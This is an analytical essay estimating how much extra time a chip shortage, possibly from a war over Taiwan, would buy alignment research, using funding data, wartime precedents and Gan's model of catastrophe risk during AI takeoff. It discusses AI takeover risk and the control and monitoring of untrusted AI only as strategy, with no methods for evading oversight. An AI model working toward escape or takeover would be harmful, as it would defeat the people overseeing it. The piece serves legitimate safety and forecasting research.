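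Long grants would also protect some researchers for a while. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, has a grant of more than $70 million over two years. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years. Newcomers have much less protection. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, and people who live on grants of that size need a new one within months.

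If one donor withdraws, the field can also lose another donor's money. Tallinn offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform, on condition that other funders matched it. Even in peacetime, donors don't always give what they announce. The Navigation Fund once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund reports that it seems not to have done so.

Some donors would shift their attention from AI safety to the war. Longview runs a nuclear weapons fund alongside its AI fund, and a conflict between two nuclear powers would make the nuclear fund look much more urgent. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes and tries to spend each extra dollar where it does the most good, so it would have to consider the same shift. Donors who give only to AI safety would be less likely to change their giving.

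A chip shortage without a war would barely affect conceptual research, but this research relies on donors willing to fund ideas that companies and governments don't yet want. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. A few donors could easily keep such work going through a war, but it could also end if they lost interest.

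### Defence work and secrecy

Armed forces would have a use for people who know how to find weaknesses in AI models. Some safety researchers could move to cyber defence without changing employer, since the OpenAI Foundation and Beckers's fund already treat cybersecurity as part of their AI safety work. Policy specialists could move even more easily, because governments would need advice on chips, export controls and military AI. Losing them might be bad for AI policy, but it wouldn't directly slow alignment experiments. A forecaster who counts all 1,100 people as alignment researchers will therefore overestimate the damage to alignment research.

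A fall in company shares would also affect where researchers work. According to Coefficient Giving, safety researchers at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, which makes it hard for nonprofits to compete. If a war wiped out much of that pay, some researchers might leave for defence contractors, but others might join nonprofits.

Secrecy could do more harm to safety research than recruitment would. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts "secret Manhattan Projects" if governments come to see AI as a security matter during a conflict. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, and many AI researchers in the country are foreign. If officials classified the most capable models, the foreign researchers could immediately lose access to them.

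People whom a government keeps out of secret work may still do research elsewhere. In 1940, British security rules kept Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists from Austria and Germany, out of radar research. They worked on uranium instead and showed that an atomic bomb was feasible. Foreign safety researchers without clearances might keep working with open models, and the military would have more trouble recruiting them.

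Governments have begun to treat AI safety as a branch of security. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute still runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so a change of name needn't end alignment funding. In a war, the greater danger would be losing the institute's staff, because a defence ministry would be strongly tempted to move people who test models for hacking ability into war work.

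### The little contact there is with China

Western donors can do little for safety research in China even now. Under a 2016 law, foreign nonprofits must register an office there or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. In the following years, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad to getting the same share at home, according to a researcher cited by ChinaTalk. Independent AI safety work in China has almost no money. The most important institutions depend on the state, and safety is only one of their tasks. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese frontier-safety research, but it also builds its own models.

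A war would end few joint projects, because few exist. It would end meetings between researchers, and probably efforts like those of Astralis, which funds safety work and international cooperation in Asia, including China. Western researchers also run many of their experiments on Chinese open models such as Qwen, and in a war the Chinese government might stop companies from releasing new ones.

These losses would slow alignment research only slightly. They would hurt the chances of an AI agreement between the two governments more, but that effect is separate from how much time the slowdown would buy for research.

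### Research in three earlier wars

The closest precedent for a war cutting researchers off from each other is the First World War. *Frontier knowledge and scientific production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied the period from 1914 to 1926, when the war and then a boycott separated Allied scientists from colleagues in Germany and the other Central Powers. Citations to recent foreign research fell, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike. The paper measured the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on the best research from their own side.

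The first group became less productive. They introduced fewer new scientific terms, fewer of their new terms later appeared in patents, and they produced far less work that other scientists considered worthy of a Nobel nomination. Access to the very best work mattered most. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who relied on the top 1 percent of research as among those who relied on the top 3 percent.

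Losing contact with China may do little harm to Western alignment research, because most of the leading work in the field comes from the United States and Britain. Chinese researchers would be cut off from that work, although they could still read whatever Western researchers published online.

The boycott of German science during and after the First World War suggests how secrecy within the West could affect safety research. A university group that studies AI safety depends on methods and models from a few companies, much as a French chemist in 1913 depended on German journals. If the government classified that work, the group would lose access to the most important results first. The boycott also outlasted the fighting by years, so an estimate shouldn't assume that openness would return as soon as a war ended.

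The war in Ukraine since 2022 shows what happens to researchers close to the fighting. *The Effects of War on Ukrainian Research* (de Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach, 2023) estimates, from a representative survey of more than 2,500 Ukrainian scientists, that about 18.5 percent had fled the country by autumn 2022. It also reports that those who left were among the most active researchers. Others stayed but changed profession. Times Higher Education reported the overall loss in its headline, *Ukraine loses fifth of research capacity after Russian invasion*. Almost half of the survey's respondents had less contact with scientists in Ukraine. Many refugees had found emergency posts abroad, but these lasted from three months to a year, and then money became very tight.

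A later study found less damage in Ukrainian social sciences and humanities. *New Study Explores Publication Activity and Migration Trends of Ukrainian Scholars* (Rozhenok, 2026) reports that the most productive scholars in these fields mostly stayed at Ukrainian institutions in the first two years of the war, and that many of them published more than before. Both findings can be true. If fewer than one scientist in five left, most of the best could have stayed even though the best were more likely to leave. Some of the papers from those two years would also have reported work done before the invasion.

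Safety researchers in California or London wouldn't have to flee bombs or work through power cuts, so the Ukrainian figure is too high an estimate of how many would be displaced. The LessWrong writer does have some doubts about staying in the San Francisco Bay Area, given the risk of sabotage. The emergency posts are a more useful comparison because they show how quickly short-term money runs out when a crisis lasts longer than donors expected.

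The Second World War is the most hopeful example. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded one of the largest programmes of applied research in American history. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention OSRD funded and found that the money created clusters of technology companies across the country and increased high-tech employment, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s.

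People who cite the success of wartime research usually have the Manhattan Project in mind. Gross and Sampat, in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, point out that the atomic bomb was one of dozens of programmes at the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which also produced medical treatments. A wartime AI programme could be similarly broad and include work on making models reliable. But they also warn against generalising too far from that war. Their results concern technologies that the government chose to fund, so they offer little reassurance to safety researchers, whose work it might not fund.

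### Armies need AI that works

A general who relies on an AI system to identify targets has strong reasons to want it to obey orders and resist enemy tampering. The military already funds this kind of research. AI Forge, a joint programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, works with CAISI to fund university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its next awards will be about $1.5 million each for one year. War budgets could expand such a programme far beyond what private donors could afford.

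The money would come with limits. AI Forge's current call for proposals is open only to American universities, and wartime officials would probably add secrecy rules and favour quick tests over long-term alignment work.

In ChinaTalk's account, China's state-run research system has more hierarchy and demands more credentials, while independent Western researchers can spend years on a strange idea that no government or company cares about yet. Some of what is now ordinary AI safety research sounded like science fiction in 2019. A field funded mainly by the state could lose this kind of work, so military funding could make up for much of the lost money without supporting the same research.

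Companies might help too. Nvidia has promised British safety and security researchers $250 million worth of compute over five years. That would be very valuable in a shortage, if Nvidia still delivered it when paying customers were desperate for compute.

### The range, and the losses on the other side

The figures below are judgments, not measurements, of the average loss of staff effort over the first two or three years, compared with a world without the shortage. They include the effects of lost donations, diversion and secrecy, but not of the loss of chips.

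| Cause of the shortage | Safety effort lost | Capability effort lost |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, embargo or natural disaster | 0 to 10 percent, best guess 5 | 0 to 5 percent, best guess 2 |
| War | 10 to 40 percent, best guess 20 | 5 to 25 percent, best guess 10 |

The best guess for safety research in a war is a loss of a fifth, which matches Ukraine's loss only by coincidence. Safety researchers are much further from danger than Ukraine's researchers, but their funding is newer and comes from fewer people. The loss would be at the low end of the range if long grants held and governments recruited mostly from elsewhere. It would reach the high end only if donations collapsed and there was also strict secrecy or heavy recruitment.

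A war would also take people and money from capability research, which estimates of wartime harm often leave out. Capability researchers would leave for defence work too, moving from training frontier models to improving drone navigation, for example, and there are far more of them to recruit than safety researchers. Investors would also have less money for AI companies. The table shows a smaller percentage loss for capability research than for safety research because AI companies are richer than nonprofits and governments would want to keep the strongest companies working.

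But even if both sides lost the same fraction of their staff, alignment research would slow more, because it depends more on people. The best guesses given earlier for compute elasticity were 0.25 for alignment research and 0.78 for capability research. In the simplest model, the compute and staff elasticities add up to 1, so the staff elasticities are 0.75 and 0.22. Losing 20 percent of staff would then slow alignment research to 85 percent of its normal speed and capability research only to 95 percent.

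If every use of chips lost 30 percent, alignment research would run at 91 percent of its normal speed and capability research at 76 percent. With the best guesses for a war, those speeds fall to 77 and 74 percent, so most of alignment's advantage disappears. Ignoring the war's further losses to capability research would leave its speed at 76 percent and make alignment's remaining advantage look about half as large as it is. The advantage would disappear entirely if safety research lost about a quarter of its staff effort instead of a fifth.

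A government could also add capability staff to build a stronger model for the war. If it increased that staff by a fifth, capability research would run at about 79 percent of its normal speed, compared with 77 percent for alignment research.

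## What extra months are worth to alignment research

The break-even rule counts every month of alignment research equally, but some months are worth more than others. A theorist might use an extra month to finish a proof that has taken four years, or researchers might use it to test a model that will be obsolete long before AI is dangerous. The value of a shortage therefore depends on which months it adds as well as how many.

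### Work that more researchers can't speed up

In 2022, some AI researchers who worried about the dangers still did work that brought advanced AI closer, because they thought it helped alignment even more. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied with a hypothetical example. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Nine hundred of these divide into five-year projects, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other hundred are four 25-year projects that nobody can shorten, because each step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer leaves too little time for the 25-year projects, even if researchers finish all 900 divisible person-years in exchange.

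The 25-year projects are an extreme case of work that needs serial research time. Soares thinks that many people can share the work of observing how today's models behave, but that theoretical work is hard to split up. He doubts that anyone would have reached general relativity without a researcher who spent years rethinking the basic concepts. He adds that progress in some fields had to wait for a new generation that could look at the problem afresh.

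Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors, gives the arithmetic. If a programme has S years of serial steps and P person-years of work that *n* researchers can share, then:

time = S + P/*n*

Take a programme with four years of serial steps and 200 person-years of other work:

| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24 |
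| 50 | 8 |
| 200 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 4.1 |
| no limit | 4 |

Adding researchers helps a lot at first, but going from 200 to 2,000 saves less than 11 months, so at that point a one-year delay in dangerous AI helps more than 1,800 extra researchers. Once a programme has all the people it can use, only a delay can help it further.

A chip shortage would delay capability research while barely slowing serial alignment work, most of which is theoretical and needs few chips. With a compute elasticity of 0.1, the top of the range for conceptual work, a 30 percent cut in compute would leave that work at about 96 percent of its normal speed. The same cut would slow capability research enough that 36 months of progress would take about 48. Theorists would gain 10 to 12 months of work, before accounting for any loss of staff.

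Staff losses affect serial work unevenly. If a fifth of the field leaves for war work, a series of steps that depends on two people will either continue as before or stop, depending on whether those two leave, rather than slow by 20 percent.

A twelve-month delay also lets a research programme finish in time only if the programme would otherwise have missed the arrival of dangerous AI by less than twelve months. If AI is equally likely to become dangerous in each of the next ten years, a four-year programme has a 60 percent chance of finishing in time, and a one-year delay raises that to 70 percent. A 25-year programme has no chance with or without the delay. If Soares's illustrative numbers are close to the truth, a shortage of a year or two would do almost nothing for alignment unless AGI is also about 25 years away, and few forecasters now expect it to take that long.

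His numbers are invented, however, and nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial. Engineering work can usually be divided among many people, and alignment may become more like engineering once researchers know what they are trying to build. If finding the right concept depends on someone happening to start in the right place, a thousand people trying different approaches are more likely to find it than ten, although each attempt still takes a minimum amount of time. Researchers also can't always tell in advance which sequence of steps matters, and sometimes they learn it from work that many people did in parallel.

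### Early months and late ones

In 2023 Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dario Amodei, who didn't sign, now says the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports him saying that studying the alignment of those models felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

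If he is right, six extra months in 2023 would have been worth little to empirical alignment research, because the models didn't yet have the faults that researchers most needed to study.

Amodei has changed his mind about extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided companies used the time to advance alignment. It would also allow more interpretability work and testing.

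The argument that extra months would help alignment research depends on two assumptions. The first is that today's models go wrong in ways that resemble how dangerous ones will. This is as plausible in a shortage as in a deliberate slowdown, because the models are the same. The second is that companies would spend the extra time on alignment, which is less likely if a shortage forces them to slow down than if they choose to.

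Fixes for today's models may also not last. Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents reduced ten alignment failures, didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They say researchers have to adapt the benchmarks to each model, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable models. A team that spent an extra early year on such fixes might have to redo much of the work for the next generation of models.

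Other early work keeps its value better. Proofs stay valid, people keep the skills they were trained in, and researchers can often adapt good tools for inspecting models to newer ones. These kinds of work also need the fewest chips, so the alignment research that an early shortage disrupts least is also the most likely to matter later.

Carlsmith expects the first part of a slowdown to bring the largest gains because researchers will start with the easiest useful work. Two years with the same models would therefore probably bring less than twice the progress of one year. A given number of extra months would help alignment research most if they were spread across every stage of AI development, with more of them towards the end.

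A chip shortage tends to add most of the extra months early, when they are less useful for alignment research. AI Futures Project makes this point about rules that hold AI research to a fixed percentage of a company's compute. Under such rules, most of the added time comes while AI is still relatively weak, because AI would normally spend longer at the early stages, and slowing everything by the same proportion adds the most time to the longest stages. Time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when the risks of haste are greater and smarter AI systems can help with alignment.

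To see the effect, divide the 36 months of the running example into four stages of increasing capability, each shorter than the last, and slow them all equally:

| Stage | Without a shortage | With a shortage | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest AI) | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 4 (most dangerous AI) | 3 months | 4 months | 1 month |

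Half of the extra year falls in the first stage and only one month in the last. Suppose a month in each stage is worth twice as much as a month in the stage before. Then putting all twelve extra months in the final stage would be worth more than three times as much as spreading them this way.

A real shortage might be somewhat better than the table suggests, because the cut in compute would deepen for as long as the shortage lasted. If it continued into takeoff, it would slow the late stages more than the early ones. The opposite would happen if supply recovered just before takeoff.

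Regulators, unlike a chip shortage, could target a slowdown at the late stages of AI development. AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use AI for their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with limits on compute, this would allow faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* goes further and accepts some risk of losing control of AI at earlier stages in exchange for more time before people hand important work over to it. It also considers an earlier pause in case the methods for controlling AI stop working before that point.

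### Whether AI would make the late months more productive

Late months would be worth far more if AI did most of the alignment research in them, as Carlsmith hopes it will. But he points out that it still matters how much time the AIs have. Losing a month of work by thousands of capable agents would set alignment research back further than losing a month of work by a few hundred people. Carlsmith also disagrees with people who would give up on technical safety work and campaign almost entirely for restraint.

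Automating alignment research works only if people can trust the AI researchers and check their results. Chen and colleagues warn that the success of their agents may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Capability researchers also get clearer feedback than alignment researchers, who can't measure whether a much smarter system will stay honest. Automation could therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research. Later months would still produce more alignment work than earlier ones, but there would be fewer of them before AI became dangerous.

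Even when research is easy to check, there is a limit to how many agents it can use. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a factory with twice the inputs can make twice the goods, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have made only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if someone can give them different tasks and combine the results. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

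Trammell treats the ability to divide and recombine research as a technology. In this model, the speed of research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of coordinating them. Progress can accelerate as much as the usual models predict if coordination improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. Otherwise, progress accelerates less or not at all.

AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But today's agents think too much alike, as Anthropic's agents did when they worked on sycophancy. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

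Trammell writes about AI research in general, but Amdahl's law applies to alignment research in the same way. If agents did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the research would go ten times faster, however many agents there were. If people had to do a fifth of the work, it would go at most five times faster.

These limits also reduce the effect of a chip shortage on automated research. Trammell notes that some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment. A company with fewer chips would first drop some parallel experiments, including duplicates, and the rest could run as fast as before. The exceptions are experiments that need thousands of chips at once and those that would have run on faster chips had they arrived.

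*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the premise that smarter AI will make alignment research more productive. It argues that automated alignment depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold it back more than any lack of intelligence. The paper is responding to AI companies' proposals to solve alignment by automating the research. The ambitious version of this plan assumes that a lack of capable researchers holds alignment back, so the research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters conclude that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

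If that is correct, early months are worth more than Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests. Building institutions takes time but hardly any chips. During a shortage, for example, a company could decide who checks the agents' results, train those people and agree on what evidence would stop a release. Without that preparation, a critical period of 6 to 12 months might pass before anyone could act on what the agents found.

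The argument could fail if institutions are easier to build than it assumes. Chen and colleagues' agents needed little more than a scoring system, a monitor and a small team of people. Companies also sometimes reorganise quickly when a danger becomes obvious, and capable AI might help them do it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests that the research may instead be held back by agents making mistakes that nobody notices. Better institutions would help with that only if they could find people or methods to spot the mistakes.

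AI agents already make measurable problems quicker to solve, so months late in takeoff should be more productive for that kind of work. Nobody has shown the same for the open-ended questions that matter most with very capable systems. A reasonable estimate is that one month of takeoff is worth one to ten ordinary months of alignment research, with a best guess of three. The low end applies if institutions limit the pace of research, and the high end if agents can do nine-tenths of the work. These figures are judgments, and they apply to months with normal access to chips.

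### When a shortage might strike

People at AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, which marks the start of takeoff. The prediction market's 37 percent chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 covers much of the same period, so a shortage could plausibly come before takeoff, come during it, or start before it and continue into it.

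Before takeoff, people still do most alignment research, and its compute elasticity is about 0.25. If a company then cuts every use of compute by 30 percent, each year of planned AI progress takes nearly 16 months, and alignment researchers complete about 14.5 months of normal work in that time, a gain of 2.5 months. During takeoff, agents do much more of the research, and the research's compute elasticity is nearer 0.5. The same cut then adds only 1.3 months of alignment work for each planned year.

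A late shortage is more useful than an early one if a takeoff month is worth more than two ordinary months. If it is worth three, the 1.3 months that a late shortage buys are worth almost four ordinary months. If all months are worth the same, the early shortage is twice as useful. But takeoff may be short. If it would have lasted only six months, a 30 percent cut throughout would buy less than three weeks, which are worth about two ordinary months at the best-guess value of three ordinary months per takeoff month.

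The worst time for a shortage to end may be just before takeoff. The shortage would give researchers extra months while AI is weak, but the catch-up afterwards could take months away when AI is most dangerous. Suppose researchers gain six months before takeoff, then lose three during it because a rapid supply of new chips speeds it up. If every month counts equally, they have gained three months overall. But if a month during takeoff is worth three earlier months, they have gained six and lost the equivalent of nine, so the shortage has left them worse off.

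That result depends on the early work being of the ordinary kind. The six early months could be worth more than anything lost later if they allowed theorists to finish a long chain of steps, or a company to build a system for checking its agents. Forecasters should therefore estimate the gain to each kind of research at each stage separately, then add the gains.

### How much the risk might fall

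A few people have published opinions about how much extra time would reduce the risk from AI. None has a way to measure the reduction, and most are writing about a deliberate slowdown.

In one example, AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group thinks American regulation could lower that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China, and that such regulation could add at most a year or so. If it added a full year, the 35-point drop would average nearly 3 percentage points a month.

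A month of chip shortage would almost certainly achieve less. In the example, outside experts assess each company's risk and the government enforces a limit, which gives companies a reason to withdraw a model that misbehaved or to choose a safer but more expensive design. Part of the 35 points comes from those choices, and a shortage gives companies no new reason to make them. The extra time in the example also comes during takeoff, when it is worth the most.

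Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He doesn't estimate how much an extra year or two would reduce that risk. Lifland (2026), replying for AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that getting the risk very low would take many years. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more able than any human), even with AI to help them. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

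Amodei and Lifland disagree less about the first year than it may seem. Cutting the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent is a great reduction, but almost nobody would call a 40 percent risk acceptable. Extra time from a shortage could therefore be valuable without coming close to making AI safe.

Carlsmith asks how quickly the risk has to fall for a delay to be worthwhile. A delay would postpone the benefits of safe and very capable AI, which might prevent many deaths and protect civilisation from other disasters. He discusses a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom, which considers only people alive today and concludes that a few years of delay is about the most they should want. In that analysis, the starting level of risk matters less than how fast it falls, and even with a 99 percent risk, waiting makes sense only if it lowers the risk quickly enough.

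Carlsmith puts the average person's background risk of death at about 0.75 percent a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. On those assumptions, a delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve for at least several years, though perhaps not for decades. The range is a threshold for deciding whether to wait, not an estimate of how much safer each year would make AI.

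If a war over Taiwan caused the slowdown, alignment research would have to reduce AI risk by more to make the slowdown worthwhile. Carlsmith notes that a slowdown does more harm if the world becomes more dangerous while it lasts, and a conflict between two nuclear powers would make it much more dangerous. If the war raised the annual risk of a non-AI catastrophe from 0.1 to 2 percent, alignment research would have to cut AI risk by about 2 percentage points a year to offset it.

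Extra time could also reduce the risk without any progress in alignment. AI Futures Project expects an early start on regulation to give officials practice and set a precedent for stricter rules later. Companies could improve their security against theft. These gains, like better public understanding of AI, don't count as time bought for alignment research, even though they might save more lives than the research does. A company's system for checking its own alignment research is a borderline case, which counts only to the extent that it helps researchers get reliable results sooner.

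## A worked estimate of the time bought

The break-even rule assumes one average speed for alignment research and leaves out any harm that AI does along the way. An estimate that combines chips, staff, delay and danger needs a fuller model, such as Gan's economic model of a single AI company during the takeoff period. Gan designed it to study deliberate slowdowns, but the same equations can describe a company that runs short of chips.

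The model appears in a series of preprints from 2026. Gan took its main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than from data, used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and then checked the output. The results show what those judgments imply if the equations are right, so they are not forecasts.

### How the model works

The company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability research produces stronger AI, which speeds up further research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

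The risk that people permanently lose control of AI has two sources. When a company runs a model of a given capability, the risk grows with the time spent at that level. Each advance to a stronger model adds a separate risk, which is the same however long the advance takes. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time, but it also adds months of exposure at each level.

In symbols, capability F runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end:

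growth of F per month = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the company's compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and ε is the compute elasticity of that research. The function φ(F) describes how much AI of capability F helps with research. Gan assumes φ rises tenfold over the takeoff period.

danger per month = (h(F) + k(F) × growth of F per month) × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of a month at level F, k(F) is the danger of each unit of advance, and S is safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of danger. If the monthly dangers add up to H over the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives a 75 percent chance.

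Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the numbers that come from AI Futures Project from those that are assumed or fitted:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe with strict regulation | 40 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start |
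| Growth of compute | doubles every 6 months | assumption |
| ε | 0.5 | assumption |
| Compute for capability research, safety and customers | 50, 5 and 45 percent | assumption |
| Danger from time spent and from advances | half each | assumption |
| Effect of a month of safety research | removes 8.3 percent of all later danger | fitted to the 40 percent judgment |

The last row has the weakest support, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The 75 percent figure is also high. Gan treats it as the top of a range and recalculates the main results starting from 25 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent for related outcomes.

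### What the model finds without a shortage

A company can reduce the danger without slowing down by moving compute from customers to safety research. Suppose customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff, equal to about two months of service. If the company spreads the extra safety work evenly, safety's share of all compute rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

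If the company does most of the extra work early, the chance falls to 51 percent. In that version, the company uses more than a third of its compute for safety at the start and returns to 5 percent by about month 15. What it learns early protects every later model, and customers lose less from an early cut because the models they use are still relatively weak. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent.

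A more drastic policy, which Gan (2026) calls "learn-then-replay" in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, stops development for a year. The company puts all its compute into safety research during that year, then follows its original development path exactly one year late. Because its compute quadruples in the meantime, repeating the path takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

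The aim is to keep the danger below about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies without delaying any level of capability by more than a year. Without safety knowledge, the final model's danger from time spent would be about 57 times that limit. Researchers would have to halve it nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all the compute. Learn-then-replay succeeds if the productivity of safety research is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. It leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at exactly 69 percent, and a 2 percent chance at the fitted value. It is hard to imagine any company accepting this plan, because customers would get nothing for 30 months.

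In the same scenario, delay helps most at the beginning of takeoff. With safety research at its usual share, a pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. AI Futures Project, by contrast, holds that time is most valuable late in takeoff. The disagreement depends on whether stronger AI makes safety research much more productive. When Gan assumes that this productivity triples over the takeoff and that half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the first day to about month 9.

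### The same takeoff without new chips

Gan doesn't model a chip shortage. The figures from here on are an independent calculation that puts one into Gan's equations.

Take the 18-month takeoff, with ε at 0.5 and compute doubling every six months. By the end, the company has eight times its original compute, and capability research gets 2.8 times as much from AI of the same capability as it would have with the original chips. Adding up the effect of compute over those 18 months gives as much research as 31.7 months with the original chips:

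(12 / ln 2) × (2^1.5 − 1) ≈ 31.7

Now suppose no new chips arrive after the first day. The company has to pass through the same levels of capability, and at each level its AI helps as much as before, so φ(F) cancels out. The takeoff therefore lengthens from 18 months to about 31.7 months.

How much safety research gains depends on its own compute elasticity, η. If safety keeps a fixed share of compute, the total safety work looks like this, measured in months at the pace of the first day:

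| η | Planned safety work | Safety work without new chips | Change | Chance of catastrophe without new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 31.7 months | +76 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.25 | 23.6 months | 31.7 months | +34 percent | 76 percent |
| 0.5 | 31.7 months | 31.7 months | none | 91 percent |
| 1 | 60.6 months | 31.7 months | −48 percent | over 99 percent |

Planned work rises with η because growing compute would have sped up safety research too. At an η of 1, safety research would have been eight times faster by the end of takeoff, and the shortage removes all of that speedup.

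The pattern follows from dividing one speed by the other. Compute multiplies the speed of safety research by K^η and the speed of capability research by K^ε, so the safety knowledge gained for each unit of capability is proportional to:

K^(η − ε)

With staff and shares fixed, a shortage buys time only if safety research depends on compute less than capability research does, which means η is smaller than ε. The exponent is then negative, and a company with less compute learns more about safety at each step towards dangerous AI. If η and ε are equal, compute makes no difference. If η is larger, a shortage leaves researchers knowing less when AI reaches each level.

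In this expression, K is the compute the company has when it reaches a given level of capability, not on a given date. If supply recovers and a company receives the whole backlog after a year without deliveries, it will reach the later levels with more compute than it would have had on the original schedule, so safety researchers gain at the early levels but lose at the later ones.

### Share or amount

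In the main version of Gan's model, safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. This corresponds to an η of zero, the row of the table in which a shortage buys the most time. That assumption is hard to believe because safety research increasingly relies on AI agents.

Gan also tests a version in which half of safety learning grows with the square root of compute. The chip shortage would then add about 27 percent to safety knowledge instead of 76 percent. If the risk at full speed were still 75 percent, the shortage would raise the chance of catastrophe to 79 percent.

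Learn-then-replay depends even more on growing compute. The original development path uses half the company's chips on the first day, the equivalent of all of them after six months, and four times as many by the end. A company whose stock stopped growing when takeoff began could spend a year on safety research, but it could then follow the original path for only six months. It could instead develop more slowly, with half its compute going to capability research throughout, but takeoff would then end nearly 44 months after it began, far beyond the one-year limit on delay.

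A shortage that kept new chips from both of two rival countries would have one advantage over an agreed pause, because the leader's warning time before the other caught up wouldn't shrink in the same way. Even when both sides observe a pause, their compute normally keeps growing, so the longer it lasts, the faster either could advance by breaking it. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but less than 6 after two years. The warning time would still shrink in a shortage if only the leader lost its supply and the rival kept building.

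### More months at each level

A shortage can increase both safety knowledge and the chance of catastrophe. With an η of 0.25, the shortage in the example increases safety knowledge by a third, but the risk still rises from 75 to 76 percent. This is because the company, without new chips, takes 2.8 times as long to pass through the last and most dangerous levels, and every extra month with models at those levels adds risk.

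This effect is large even when η is zero. The additional knowledge alone would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 45 percent, but the longer exposure raises it to 63 percent.

At an η of 0.5, researchers know exactly as much at each level as they would have without the shortage, but the risk still rises to 91 percent. The estimated time bought would be zero, even though the shortage would be very harmful on Gan's assumptions.

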